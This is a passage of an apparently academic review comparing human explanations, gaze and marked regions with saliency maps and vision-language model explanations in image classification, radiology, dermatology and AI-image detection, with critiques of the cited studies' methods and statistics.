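A clustering program then divided the participants into two groups with similar eye movements. One group had large regions that covered much of the picture, which the researchers called an explorative pattern. The other had small regions on the main object, a focused pattern. Each person also received a score for how explorative their gaze was:

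$$EF=\frac{L_E-L_F}{|L_E|+|L_F|}.$$

Here $L_E$ and $L_F$ are the log probabilities of the person's fixations under the explorative and focused groups' models. If $L_E$ is −900 and $L_F$ is −1,000, the score is 100/1,900, or about 0.05, and the person is closer to the explorative group. The program had to produce two groups, so the result does not show that people naturally fall into two types.

People with a focused gaze classified images faster than people with an explorative gaze (945 versus 1,015 milliseconds on average) and just as accurately. In the explanation task, 47 people had an explorative gaze and 15 had a focused one. The explorative group looked more at the image and less at the box they were typing in.

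A person's score in one task hardly predicted their score in the other, with a correlation of 0.16 that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With 61 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and 0.4, so there may be a modest link. But someone who scans the whole picture while explaining may well have looked at only one part when classifying it, so researchers cannot use gaze from the explanation task as a record of how that person chose the label.

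### Effectiveness and diagnosticity

Qi and colleagues measured the quality of the explanations in two ways. Effectiveness is how well an explanation would teach a beginner to recognise the category. Two computer vision specialists, who could see the pictures, rated it from 1 to 7. Diagnosticity is how easily readers who already know the categories can work out the label from the words alone. For this measure, 124 other people each guessed the labels for 160 explanations without seeing the pictures. Two people guessed for each explanation, and the score is the share of correct guesses.

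An explanation can score high on one measure and low on the other. Most adults can tell from "a long chair for several people" that the picture shows a sofa, but the description does not help a child who has never seen a chair. Across participants, the two measures were not reliably correlated (r = −0.16).

| Gaze while explaining | Effectiveness (1 to 7) | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Explorative | 4.4 | 0.53 |
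| Focused | 3.7 | 0.63 |

These averages are adjusted for participants' scores on an English vocabulary test. Both differences remained statistically clear.

The researchers also scored the content of each explanation. For visual content they used the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, a list of ratings of how strongly people experience each word's meaning through sight and the other senses. "Black and white stripes" scores high. For conceptual content they used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree of categories, and measured how close each noun was to the label. The usual formula is

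$$\text{similarity}=\frac{1}{1+d},$$

where $d$ is the number of steps between two words. "Chair" and "sofa" are both kinds of seat, so they are two steps apart and have a similarity of ⅓.

The table shows how a person's average scores correlated with their gaze and with the quality of their explanations.

| Content of the explanation | Explorative gaze | Effectiveness | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|
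| Visual strength | 0.44 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| Similarity to the label | −0.29 | −0.42 | 0.31 |

People who looked around more wrote more about what they could see, and the specialists rated such explanations better for teaching. People with a focused gaze used words closer in meaning to the label, which helped readers guess it.

The word scores are crude because they average over single words, so "has stripes" and "has no stripes" get nearly the same visual score. The program also used the first dictionary sense of every word, so it would treat a mouse next to a laptop as a rodent. Such errors make individual scores unreliable but probably matter less for averages over 160 explanations.

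Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*, had analysed the explanation task on its own. They found that people described natural categories in more visual words and used words closer to the label for artificial ones. They also asked whether the wording accounted for the link between gaze and quality. Their analysis splits the total association $c$ into a direct part and the parts that run through each measure of the text:

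$$c=c'+\sum_i a_i b_i,$$

where $a_i$ is how much text measure $i$ changes with gaze, and $b_i$ is how much quality changes with that measure when gaze and the other measures stay the same. The three text measures were visual strength, similarity to the label, and how strongly the words evoke bodily action. For effectiveness, $c$ was 17.24, so a difference of 0.05 on the gaze scale went with about 0.86 rating points. Only 0.67 of the 17.24 remained as the direct part. For diagnosticity, only the path through visual strength was statistically clear.

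This analysis cannot establish whether people looked around before or after deciding what to write. Those who happened to look around may have noticed more details and written them down. Or they may have first decided to list visible details, which would have required them to look around.

Both quality measures capture an explanation's effect on its reader, which is closer to plausibility, so they don't show whether a stated reason is faithful.

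### Gaze compared with saliency maps

Qi and colleagues explained the output of a ResNet-50 network with saliency maps from Grad-CAM, RISE, and a version of RISE that corrects for random masks covering some pixels more often than others. For each image they made four human attention maps, one for each combination of task and gaze pattern. They compared these with the saliency maps using cosine similarity and KL divergence.

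With every method, the saliency maps matched people's gaze more closely when people were explaining than when they were classifying. The match was closest for the explorative group while explaining. In all four combinations of group and task, corrected RISE matched people's gaze best, followed by RISE and then Grad-CAM.

As a baseline, the researchers compared hand-drawn outlines of the object with people's explorative gaze in the explanation task, where the saliency maps had done best. The outlines matched this gaze better than Grad-CAM did, about as well as RISE, and less well than corrected RISE. The object's location alone therefore predicted people's gaze better than the Grad-CAM maps did.

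Corrected RISE beat the outline, so its maps contained some information about where people look within or around the object. But an outline gives every part of the object the same value, while people tend to look at the middle of an object or at an animal's head. Any map with a peak there could beat an outline, even if the map did not depend on what the network had learned. Corrected RISE maps from a network with random weights would test this.

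The researchers suggest that the saliency maps resemble gaze during explanation because both cover all the relevant features, whereas a person classifying a picture needs only enough evidence to decide. A simpler explanation could be that more gaze data was recorded during the explanation task. Participants named the pictures within about a second, which leaves time for only a few fixations, but they looked for much longer while typing. In the explanation task, the explorative group was also three times as large as the focused group, and its members made more fixations. A map made from few fixations consists of scattered spots and matches a broad heatmap poorly, even if the people and the network use the same areas. The researchers could check this by sampling the same number of fixations from each condition before making the maps.

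They also offer a psychological reason for how the methods ranked. RISE hides parts of a picture and records the effect on the model's output, and people like explanations that point to an observable cause. But a gaze map shows only where people looked, not whether they were thinking about causes. RISE also produces smooth maps, and smoothness alone can raise agreement with gaze.

### From words to gaze to maps

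Qi and colleagues related the words to gaze and the gaze to saliency maps, but never compared the words with the maps. Two such links do not establish a third. If words correlate with gaze at $r_{wg}$ and gaze with maps at $r_{gm}$, the correlation between words and maps can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{wg}\,r_{gm}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{wg}^2)(1-r_{gm}^2)}.$$

The correlation between visual words and explorative gaze, $r_{wg}$, was 0.44. Even if gaze correlated 0.80 with the saliency maps, the correlation between words and maps could be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.89.

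The actual evidence is even weaker. The link between words and gaze comes from comparing people, with those who look around more using more visual words on average, while the link between gaze and saliency maps comes from comparing pictures, using gaze data from whole groups. Neither link shows whether the saliency map for a particular picture of a zebra is bright on the stripes when people mention the stripes.

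The experiment did produce the data needed to compare explanations directly with saliency maps. Its 62 participants gave up to 9,920 explanations for 160 pictures. Researchers could mark the parts of a picture that each explanation names and measure how well they match that picture's saliency map. The map for another picture from the same category would serve as a control.

Language is another limitation. Only seven of the 62 participants were native English speakers, although the others had started learning English at age five on average. People with better vocabulary scores wrote explanations that the specialists rated as more effective (r = 0.28). Someone who noticed a harp's curved neck but did not know what to call it might have written only about the strings. The researchers adjusted for vocabulary when they compared the gaze groups, but this cannot recover features that people left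 out because they lacked the words.

### Kabgere's ten pictures

In an experiment from December 2025, Kabgere asked people more directly how they had chosen a label. Twelve classmates and colleagues filled in an online form about ten pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. For each picture, they gave a label, a short explanation and a confidence rating. They also reported their strategies, such as "Shape" or "Texture", and the part of the picture they had focused on. The network, a ResNet-18, reached about 70 percent accuracy on the standard test pictures and labelled seven of these ten correctly.

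Participants mostly reported using shape and familiarity, while the Grad-CAM maps highlighted small areas. Kabgere concluded that people recognise typical shapes and the network relies on local textures. The evidence does not support this contrast, because a small highlighted area can contain shape or texture. Kabgere describes the map of the correctly labelled airplane as strongest on "the wing and body edges", and edges make up a shape. For a deer that the network called an airplane, Kabgere first describes the highlighted area as diagonal shapes and later as patches that look like fur, so the same heatmap served as evidence of both shape and texture.

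People's typed reasons were often as local as the saliency maps. They mentioned a cat's ears and whiskers, the outlines of wheels and the door of a car. A small highlighted area is therefore not enough to show that a model used texture, since by that standard these answers would count as texture too.

Kabgere cites earlier research in which convolutional networks relied on texture more than shape, and the same may be true of this network. To find out, a researcher could change the texture of the airplane while keeping its outline, then see whether the network's label changed. Participants could label the same altered pictures to test whether they use shape, as they reported.

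### Errors in the printed answers

The paper states that all participants labelled every picture correctly, but its table of sample responses contains three wrong labels. In all three cases, the network gave the picture the same wrong label.

| Picture | Participant's label | Network's label | Reported strategies | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Deer | Deer | Guessing, texture | "Looks fuzzy, could be deer" |
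| Bird | Cat | Cat | Texture, guessing | "Fur texture seems like cat" |
| Deer | Airplane | Airplane | Guessing | "Not sure, guessing airplane" |

The confidence ratings are also inconsistent. The participant who mistook the deer for an airplane gave a confidence rating of 2, but the summary table lists 3 as the lowest rating for that picture.

An appendix prints 14 of the 120 answers that twelve people would have given for ten pictures. All eleven correct answers list shape as a strategy, and none of the three wrong ones do. Only two answers list texture, and both are wrong. In this small sample, reported shape and texture distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, rather than people from the network. This may be because people can name a shape when the picture is clear enough to recognise, and cite fuzziness instead when it isn't.

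If the wrong labels are real, they are evidence against Kabgere's conclusion. If each wrong answer were equally likely to be any of the nine other labels, all three would match the network's errors by chance only once in 729 cases. This overstates the evidence, because some confusions are more likely than others and the paper does not describe how the sample was chosen. Still, people and networks that rely on different information should not often make the same unusual mistakes. Only the full set of answers could show whether the table or the text is correct.

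Kabgere also writes in the results section that the areas people said they had focused on "will be compared" with the heatmaps, but the rest of the paper gives no score for this comparison. The closest it comes is a remark about the deer that the network classified as an airplane. Kabgere contrasts the heatmap with people's focus on the antlers, at the "top" of the picture. But the two answers printed for that picture give the focus as "bottom" and "center". Kabgere also describes the bright area of the heatmap as near the top, so the locations would have agreed if people had focused there.

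A score would have been hard to interpret anyway, because ten of the 14 printed answers give the focus as "center", so the comparison would mostly have tested whether the heatmaps were bright in the middle. Readers cannot make the comparison themselves, because the paper shows only three of the ten heatmaps. The experiment provides examples of reasons and maps for the same pictures, but it did not measure how well they match.

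### Reasons for calling an image AI-generated

Telling a photograph from an AI-generated image is usually harder than recognising an airplane. People often have to search for clues, so the reasons they give may reveal more about how they decided.

Two studies from 2026 collected typed reasons without saliency maps. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) analysed comments on a Reddit forum where people debate whether images, videos and sound recordings are real. Of the comments that mentioned anatomy, 66.3 percent concluded that the item was AI-generated, compared with 53.1 percent of all comments. The difference does not show that odd anatomy led people to that conclusion, because a commenter who already suspected an image might have looked for a strange hand as confirmation.

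In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), participants watched videos, judged each one real or fake, and explained why in an interview. The researchers found 7,476 mentions of cues, an average of 2.9 per answer, and sorted them under 419 labels, 151 of which were reasons to think a video was real. A comparison that assigns each answer to a single category would miss most of this detail.

Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, came closer to comparing reasons with heatmaps. They showed 100 people AI-generated images from a set of 52 and asked them to click on one or two places that looked artificial and type an explanation. They made a human attention map by drawing a circle around each click and adding up the circles. They also trained four networks to detect AI-generated images and applied 16 saliency methods to these networks.

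The researchers sorted the explanations into twelve categories and made a separate human map for each, using only the clicks that came with explanations in that category. The table gives some of the cosine similarities between these maps and the saliency maps. Each figure is the highest average for any method on any of the networks.

| Reason people gave | Best average similarity |
|---|---|
| Unusual behaviour of a famous person | 0.43 |
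| Shape, appearance or anatomy | 0.38 |
| Texture and details | 0.38 |
| Perspective and lighting | 0.29 |
| Meaningless or illegible writing | 0.22 |
| Unnaturally blurred background | 0.18 |
| All reasons about visual quality | 0.47 |
| All reasons about realism of content | 0.46 |

Poletti and colleagues infer from the lower scores for single categories that the networks combine many simple features and do not pick out the particular faults that people name. But splitting the clicks can lower the scores on its own. Suppose a heatmap is equally bright on a face and a hand. Half of the participants click on the face and mention its shape, and the other half click on the hand and mention its texture. The map of all clicks matches the heatmap perfectly and has a cosine similarity of 1. Each separate map covers only one of the two places and scores

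$$\frac{1\times1+0\times1}{\sqrt{1^2+0^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}=0.71,$$

even though the heatmap covers everything that people mentioned. With four places instead of two, the score for each would be 0.5. To measure this effect, the researchers could divide the clicks at random into groups of the same sizes and score those groups too.

The scores also lack a baseline. When an image contained people, participants chose them 69.7 percent of the time, mostly clicking on faces and hands, so an outline of the faces and hands might match the clicks as well as the heatmaps do. The low score of 0.22 for illegible writing is suggestive, because writing has a definite location that people can point to, but judging how low that score is would require a baseline.

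The task also limits the result. All the images were AI-generated, and the instructions told participants to look for signs of AI generation. Participants did not have to decide whether an image was real, so their reasons describe faults they could find rather than how they reached a decision. The typed reasons affected only how the clicks were grouped. Someone who clicked on a hand and wrote "too many fingers" contributed the same circle as someone who clicked there and wrote "the skin is too smooth."

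### Faithfulness of the detectors' maps

Poletti and colleagues did not test whether their saliency maps were faithful, arguing that the papers introducing the methods had already established this. But a method can be faithful for one network and not for another. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness of maps for networks trained to spot AI-generated pictures among customers' review photographs. They ran a deletion test on each map and compared the fall in the network's score with the fall that a random map produced.

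On fully generated images, only eight of seventeen maps did better than the random one. Methods that hide parts of the image did best, and no variant of Grad-CAM had an advantage. For an earlier version of the network, which classified 96 of 100 AI-edited pictures as real, the researchers could not show that any map was better than random. They warn that failing the test does not prove that a map is uninformative. They also did not test Poletti and colleagues' networks. But half of the 16 methods in Poletti and colleagues' study belong to the Grad-CAM family or closely resemble it, so those maps need the same test before a mismatch with people's reasons can count as evidence about the networks.

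Detectors can also rely on information people cannot see. Kuturin and colleagues' real photographs were WebP files, and their generated images were JPEG files. Their best network scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but only 0.7254 after they converted the generated images to WebP, so it had mostly learned to recognise the file format. Compression traces can extend over the whole image, but a heatmap may still be brightest on a hand. A participant who mentions that hand would then seem to agree with a network that was responding to the file format.

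*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) found that existing detectors underused the visible faults that researchers had marked in generated images. Training a detector to attend to the marked areas improved its results on other image collections, though it worked best when it could also use information from outside those areas. Such a detector would probably agree better with people's reasons, but the training would have caused that agreement, so it would not show how detectors normally work.

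Researchers could also train a network on people's judgements and treat its heatmap as a record of which parts of an image people use. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested this idea on 1,367 AI-generated images that people had rated for how authentic they looked. Several kinds of network predicted the ratings with about 80 percent of the highest accuracy that noise in the ratings allowed. Retraining the same kind of network usually gave similar heatmaps, but different kinds gave heatmaps that agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings equally well. Predicting people's ratings therefore does not reveal which parts of an image they used, and a match between their reasons and one network's heatmap may depend on which network the researcher chose.

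## Words and maps from the same source in experts, annotators and vision-language models

When a person's words don't match a network's heatmap, two things differ at once: the classifier and the format. The two records might disagree even if the person and the network classified the picture in the same way. Researchers can separate these causes by collecting words and a map from each source:

| | Words | Map |
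|---|---|---|
| Person | Stated reason | Gaze, clicks or marked regions |
| Model | Written explanation | Saliency map |

Each row of the table covers one classifier, and each column covers one format. Two entries in the same row or column therefore differ in only one of these, while a person's words and a network's map differ in both.

Suppose a person types "wings" and later marks the important parts of the same airplane. The region for "wings" has a Dice overlap of 0.50 with the person's own marks and 0.45 with a network's map, so the person's marks match the words only slightly better than the network's map does. If the marks and the map overlap by 0.85, the difference in format between words and maps is the more likely cause of the mismatch, but if they overlap by only 0.20, the person and the network also pick out different places.

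People tend to mark what they have just named, so agreement between a person's words and marks doesn't show that either is faithful. Researchers can reduce this effect by collecting the words and marks on different days.

A network that outputs only class scores, like Kabgere's, cannot explain its classifications in words. A program could describe the network's heatmap, but the description would only restate the map in words. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, can supply both a verbal explanation and a saliency map.

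### Annotators who justified and marked an answer

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built two large datasets of human explanations in both words and maps. VQA-X contains questions about pictures, such as "Is this a healthy meal?" ACT-X contains photographs of people doing one of 397 activities, such as mowing a lawn, and is closer to ordinary image classification.

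| | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 28,180 | 18,030 |
| Written explanations | 41,817 | 54,090 |
| Average length in words | 8.6 | 14.0 |
| Sets of marked regions | 6,000 | 6,000 |

For ACT-X, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because" in at least ten words, without naming the activity. For VQA-X, they wrote what would follow "because", according to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an early abstract about the same project. To make the marks, online workers outlined the objects or regions that best justified the answer. In every task, annotators received the answer in advance, so their explanations record what people consider good evidence for a label rather than how they reached one.

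Park and colleagues don't say whether the same worker wrote the explanation and marked the picture, and they report no score for how well the words match the marks. A model they trained gives indirect evidence of that match. It used one attention map to choose an answer and another to write an explanation. Each map is a grid of weights for how much the model draws on each part of a picture. The explanation part learned from people's sentences but never from their marks. The table gives the rank correlation of each map with people's marks.

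| Attention map | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| For choosing the answer | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| For writing the explanation | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Training the model to write explanations like people's brought its attention closer to the regions people mark. That would be unlikely if the words and marks referred to unrelated parts of the pictures. But Park and colleagues' simple baselines were a random point and a uniform map, which both score about zero. A blob in the centre or an outline of the person might also have done well. The ACT-X figures suggest, too, that a model can use different parts of a picture when it answers and when it explains.

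Some content suits only words or only a map. Asked whether a man was leaning forward, the model's explanation was only that he was riding a wave, while its map made his posture easy to see. For a question about whether it was cloudy, the words "clear blue" conveyed the answer, which a map of the sky couldn't do. Park and colleagues also left out questions such as the colour of a banana because people find the answers hard to explain, so their collection favours questions whose answers people can put into words.

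### Radiologists' dictation, gaze and marks

In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (2021), Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues recorded words, gaze and marks from the same people. Five radiologists dictated reports on chest x-rays while an eye tracker followed their gaze and software recorded when they said each word. After each report, the radiologist chose abnormalities from a list and drew an ellipse around each one. The dataset contains 3,032 readings with gaze and dictation, covering 2,616 x-rays.

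The researchers compared each reading's gaze map with the ellipses that the same radiologist had drawn, and the average correlation was 0.380. A map of the radiologists' average gaze over many x-rays, adjusted to the position of the chest, had a correlation of 0.326 with the ellipses. Most of the agreement therefore came from where radiologists usually look. This is expected, because a radiologist also has to examine healthy areas to rule out disease.

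On 200 x-rays, radiologists were most likely to be looking inside the ellipse that matched an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they mentioned it. Researchers who want to match gaze to a word should therefore use the seconds before the word rather than the whole reading. Even this gaze may serve the description rather than the diagnosis, since Qi and colleagues found that people look around more when they explain.

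The timing result applies only to reports that mentioned every abnormality the radiologist later selected, because Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues left the other x-rays out of the timing analysis. They had told the radiologists to select abnormalities even if they had forgotten to mention them, so a radiologist may have seen an abnormality that the dictated report omits.

All five radiologists read the same 50 x-rays in one phase, so their agreement gives a reference point for both formats. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on the labels, corrected for chance. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap of two ellipses $A$ and $B$:

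$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It is stricter than Dice. For one pair of regions, an IoU of 0.27 equals a Dice score of 0.43.

| Abnormality | Agreement on the label (kappa) | Overlap of the ellipses (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal lining of the lungs | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Enlarged outline of the heart | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.25 | 0.37 |

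Radiologists agreed most on whether the lining of the lungs was abnormal, but their ellipses for it overlapped least. The heart is large and compact, while changes to the lining can be thin and spread along the edge of the lung, so small differences in drawing reduce the overlap more. A heatmap with an IoU of 0.27 against one radiologist's ellipse would match about as well as a second radiologist's ellipse for the lining of the lungs, but would be a poor match for an enlarged heart.

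### Dermatologists' features and regions

Dermatologists share a vocabulary for what they see in magnified pictures of skin, which makes their reasons easier to compare. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues used this vocabulary to collect all four records in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023). Clinicians first diagnosed pictures of melanomas and harmless moles without help. They chose their reasons from a fixed list of features and marked where they saw each one. The study included 116 clinicians in all.

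The researchers had trained a network on 3,611 pictures in which 14 dermatologists had marked and named such features. The network also names features, and Grad-CAM produces its saliency map. The network diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two features of melanoma, so the features it names determine its diagnosis, but how it detects each feature is still unknown.

Dice overlap can be calculated for lists of features as well as for image areas. If a clinician lists two features, the network's output lists three, and one feature is on both lists, the score is (2 × 1)/(2 + 3) = 0.4.

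| Comparison | Average Dice score |
|---|---|
| Features named by a clinician and the network | 0.27 |
| Features named by two clinicians | 0.28 |
| Regions of a clinician and the network | 0.48 |
| Regions of a clinician and an ordinary network | 0.39 |

Clinicians agreed with one another only slightly more than they agreed with the network, which scored 0.27. But the network had learned from dermatologists' annotations, so its agreement with them isn't evidence that networks normally use these features.

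The feature scores also depend on the diagnosis. The average was 0.46 in 366 cases in which the clinician and the network both diagnosed melanoma, and 0.23 in 505 cases in which both diagnosed a mole. These cases alone account for almost the entire average over all 1,089 cases:

$$\frac{366 \times 0.46 + 505 \times 0.23}{1089} = 0.26.$$

In the other 218 cases, where the diagnoses presumably differed, the features hardly overlapped. Two clinicians can also disagree about the diagnosis, so a fairer comparison would use only pairs who gave the same diagnosis.

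Chanda and colleagues compared the explaining network's regions with those of an ordinary network but not with a second clinician's, so the region scores have no human reference point. The explaining network may also have done better simply because its maps were concentrated on the mole or melanoma, where its average Grad-CAM value was 35.9 times as high as outside, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. An outline of the mole or melanoma would therefore be a useful baseline.

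In the journal version of the study, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) warn that a dermatologist who finds a relevant feature in a bright region of the map will assume that the network used it, although the map shows only which region was important. The list of named features is meant to show which features the network used.

In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 pictures with help from AI. Their accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI explained its diagnoses than when it did not. They made more fixations when a case was complex or when they disagreed with the AI. A gaze map can therefore reflect how hard a picture was as well as which parts were relevant.

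### Spoken explanations for different listeners

Radiologists and dermatologists who choose from a list can't adapt their reasons to a listener. Kaufman and Kirsh (2022), in *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, studied freer explanations by seven attending (fully qualified) radiologists and six residents (doctors in specialist training). Each explained about 12 chest x-rays of possible COVID-19 patients aloud. Before each x-ray, the researchers asked them to imagine explaining it to an attending radiologist, a resident or a medical student. Half of the x-rays came up again with a different imagined listener.

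| Average per explanation | For an attending | For a resident | For a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 110 | 151 | 280 |
| Remarks on how to recognise a finding | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.85 |
| Remarks on how to read x-rays | 0.31 | 0.53 | 2.67 |
| Hedging (weighted score) | 7.95 | 10.40 | 12.72 |

Explainers typically began by directing the listener to a region ("this blob"). They then named the finding, such as a "ground glass opacity", said what disease it suggested, and sometimes recommended a next step. They could hedge at any point, for example when they were sure that a patch was real but unsure what it meant. A heatmap doesn't show where to look first, how two regions are connected or why either matters. Systems that produce heatmaps usually add only one probability for the whole diagnosis.

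The table also shows that comparing words with maps can mislead, because explanations vary with the listener. Explanations for students were two and a half times as long as those for attending radiologists and contained more hedging, although the explainers and the kind of x-ray were the same. A researcher who counted the features in these explanations and compared them with a single heatmap would find a different match for each listener.

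An explanation may also not follow the order in which the diagnosis was made. Most explanations described what was visible and then what it meant, but one participant described starting with a hypothesis based on the patient's situation and then searching the x-ray for evidence.

Kaufman and Kirsh didn't record gaze or score the explanations against heatmaps. They based their contrast between explanations and heatmaps on how heatmaps work, and their figures come from only 13 people.

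### Bird watchers, arrows and heatmaps

In interviews reported in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* (Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues, 2022), a birder identified a Bell's vireo from a photograph and circled its legs, bill, eye area, wings and tail while describing them. The birder said that the legs were thicker than a warbler's and that the eye area mattered because it had "faint spectacles" rather than bold ones. A heatmap could highlight every circled area without conveying these comparisons or the absence of bold spectacles.

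The same researchers asked 21 expert bird watchers to rate explanations from 1 to 7. Labelled arrows like those in bird guides got a median of 7 for emphasising the right areas, and Grad-CAM heatmaps got 3. The explanations differed in content as well as format, because the arrows pointed to features that experts use and the heatmaps came from a network.

In another of their experiments, 336 students learned to tell apart pairs of similar birds. Students who saw labelled arrows learned in fewer trials. Those who saw heatmaps, which the researchers had drawn by hand to highlight the same features as the arrows, did no better than students who saw only the correct answer. The labels evidently contained information that the highlighted regions alone did not convey. But the experiment measured how much the explanations helped learners, not what anyone had used to classify a bird.

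A network's map can also vary for reasons unrelated to format. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same pictures, starting from different random weights. For one bird, Grad-CAM highlighted a different feature for each network, and birders use both features. An expert who named only one of these features would seem to agree with only one of the networks. This is a single example, and Re Depaolini and Hasson found that retraining usually gave similar maps.

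In *User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification*, Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani tried to make maps match experts' reasons more closely. They averaged the LIME maps of 11 networks, which can reveal features that any one network ignores. They also made contrasting maps by subtracting the evidence for a similar species. Expert bird watchers rated how well the maps emphasised the areas they considered important. Among 26 experts, the median rating was 5.5 for averaged maps and 4.0 for standard ones. Among another 19, it was 5.0 for contrasting maps and 4.5 for standard ones. But an averaged map doesn't describe any single network, and it may match an expert's reasons better than the map of any network that actually classified the bird.

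### Checking a model's explanation against its own attributions

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) tested whether vision-language models rely on the same parts of the input when they answer and when they explain. They used CC-SHAP, a measure they had introduced for text-only models in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023).

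The measure starts from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the $p$ parts of the input, which are pieces of text and patches of the picture. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the model's output when it receives only the parts in the set $S$. The contribution of part $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{S \not\ni j} \binom{p-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big),$$

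which is the average change in probability when part $j$ joins the others.

Suppose the input has two parts, a question and a picture. The probability of the answer "yes" is 0.5 with neither, 0.8 with the question alone, 0.6 with the picture alone and 0.9 with both. The question raises the probability by 0.3 whether or not the picture is present, so its value is 0.3. The picture adds 0.1 either way, which is a quarter of the total contribution.

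An explanation has many words, and each has its own set of Shapley values. Parcalabescu and Frank scale each set so that its absolute values add up to one, then average over the words. This gives a list of contributions for the explanation, and the same steps give one for the answer. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when the contributions are identical and −1 when they are opposite. For example, two picture patches and two question words might contribute (0.1, 0, 0.6, 0.3) to the answer and (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) to the explanation. The picture's share rises from 10 to 50 percent, but CC-SHAP is 0.75, so the two measures are worth reporting separately.

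Parcalabescu and Frank tested four models with 7 billion parameters each. The table gives the results for 100 questions about pictures, which the models answered first and then explained.

| Model | Picture's share in the answer | Picture's share in the explanation | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 13% | 37% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 3% | 31% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 11% | 16% | 0.12 |
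| mPLUG-Owl3 | 15% | 17% | 0.43 |

All four models relied mainly on text when answering and more on the picture when explaining their answers. In a multiple-choice test with captions, the average CC-SHAP was slightly negative for every model except mPLUG-Owl3, which scored 0.12. If a single model's answer and explanation depend on such different parts of the input, a mismatch between a person's words and a network's map is weak evidence that the person and the network classify differently. But these models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest was the most consistent.

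CC-SHAP doesn't check the content of the explanation. A model could write "it has wings" while both its answer and its explanation depended on the sky, and still score 1. A model that recognised the wings and then also described the runway would score lower, even if its stated reason was correct. Because the measure only compares two maps from the same model, a researcher who wanted to check the stated reason would still have to locate the named features in the picture and compare them with the map for the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call it a measure of self-consistency, not faithfulness. It also has the limits of SHAP, including those shown by Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

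Earlier tests edit the input or the explanation and check whether the answer changes, but they can give misleading results when answers are free text. In one, researchers cut the model's reasoning short and count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness. In another, they paraphrase the reasoning and count a changed answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. On picture questions, all three models given these tests scored 100 percent on the first and 0 percent on the second. A model would get the same scores if it only worded its answer differently each time.

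### Other checks from 2025 and 2026

A model may write part of an explanation from language habits, without using the picture. To find the words that depend on the picture, *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) masks the whole picture and selects words whose scores change by more than a set amount. Its maps had a smaller advantage over other methods for answers to questions than for captions, which the paper attributes to answers relying more on reasoning and language habits. A saliency map for a whole explanation can therefore combine results for words that depend on the picture and words that don't.

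*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) measures how far a model's answer departs from what it would say from language alone. It trains an additional network to predict Shapley values, which could save much of the 7 to 25 minutes that CC-SHAP needs per example. During training, it scores the picture and text separately because the picture often has many more parts and would dominate a joint cosine. Parcalabescu and Frank dealt with this by cutting the picture into about as many patches as the text had pieces.

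In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) tested models' stated reasons by editing the visual features that an explanation named and checking whether the answer and explanation changed accordingly. In 120 examples with several models, they found substantial gaps between the features that models cited and those that affected their answers.

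In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a model receives two inputs and reports what it would have answered from each one alone. The researchers then run it on each input separately. For example, the model might answer "airplane" from a picture and a caption, and claim that only the picture supports this answer. If it answers "bird" from the picture alone and "airplane" from the caption alone, the claim is wrong. The researchers caution that a model's claims and behaviour can have similar totals over many examples even when they disagree on individual ones.

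A reason can fail such tests and still seem good. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) measures plausibility by scoring whether an explanation fits the picture and whether it supports the model's answer over the alternatives. For a picture of an airplane with visible wings, "it has wings" would score well on both, even if the model had relied on the sky.

Vision-language models also learned to write from human text, so they may give the same reasons as people without classifying pictures in the same way. Researchers could test this by giving a model only the word "airplane" and asking how to recognise an airplane in a picture. If the model mentions wings without seeing the photograph, its agreement with a participant who typed "Looks like wings" is weak evidence of how either of them classified the photograph.

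## Whether the two records can be compared in principle

Suppose that a participant labels a photograph "zebra" and types "it has stripes", and that a network's heatmap for the same photograph is bright on the animal's flank. To conclude that the person and the network classify zebras in the same way, a researcher must assume four things:

1. The stated reason names what led the person to the label.
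2. The saliency map shows what led the network to the label.
3. One vocabulary of features can describe both.
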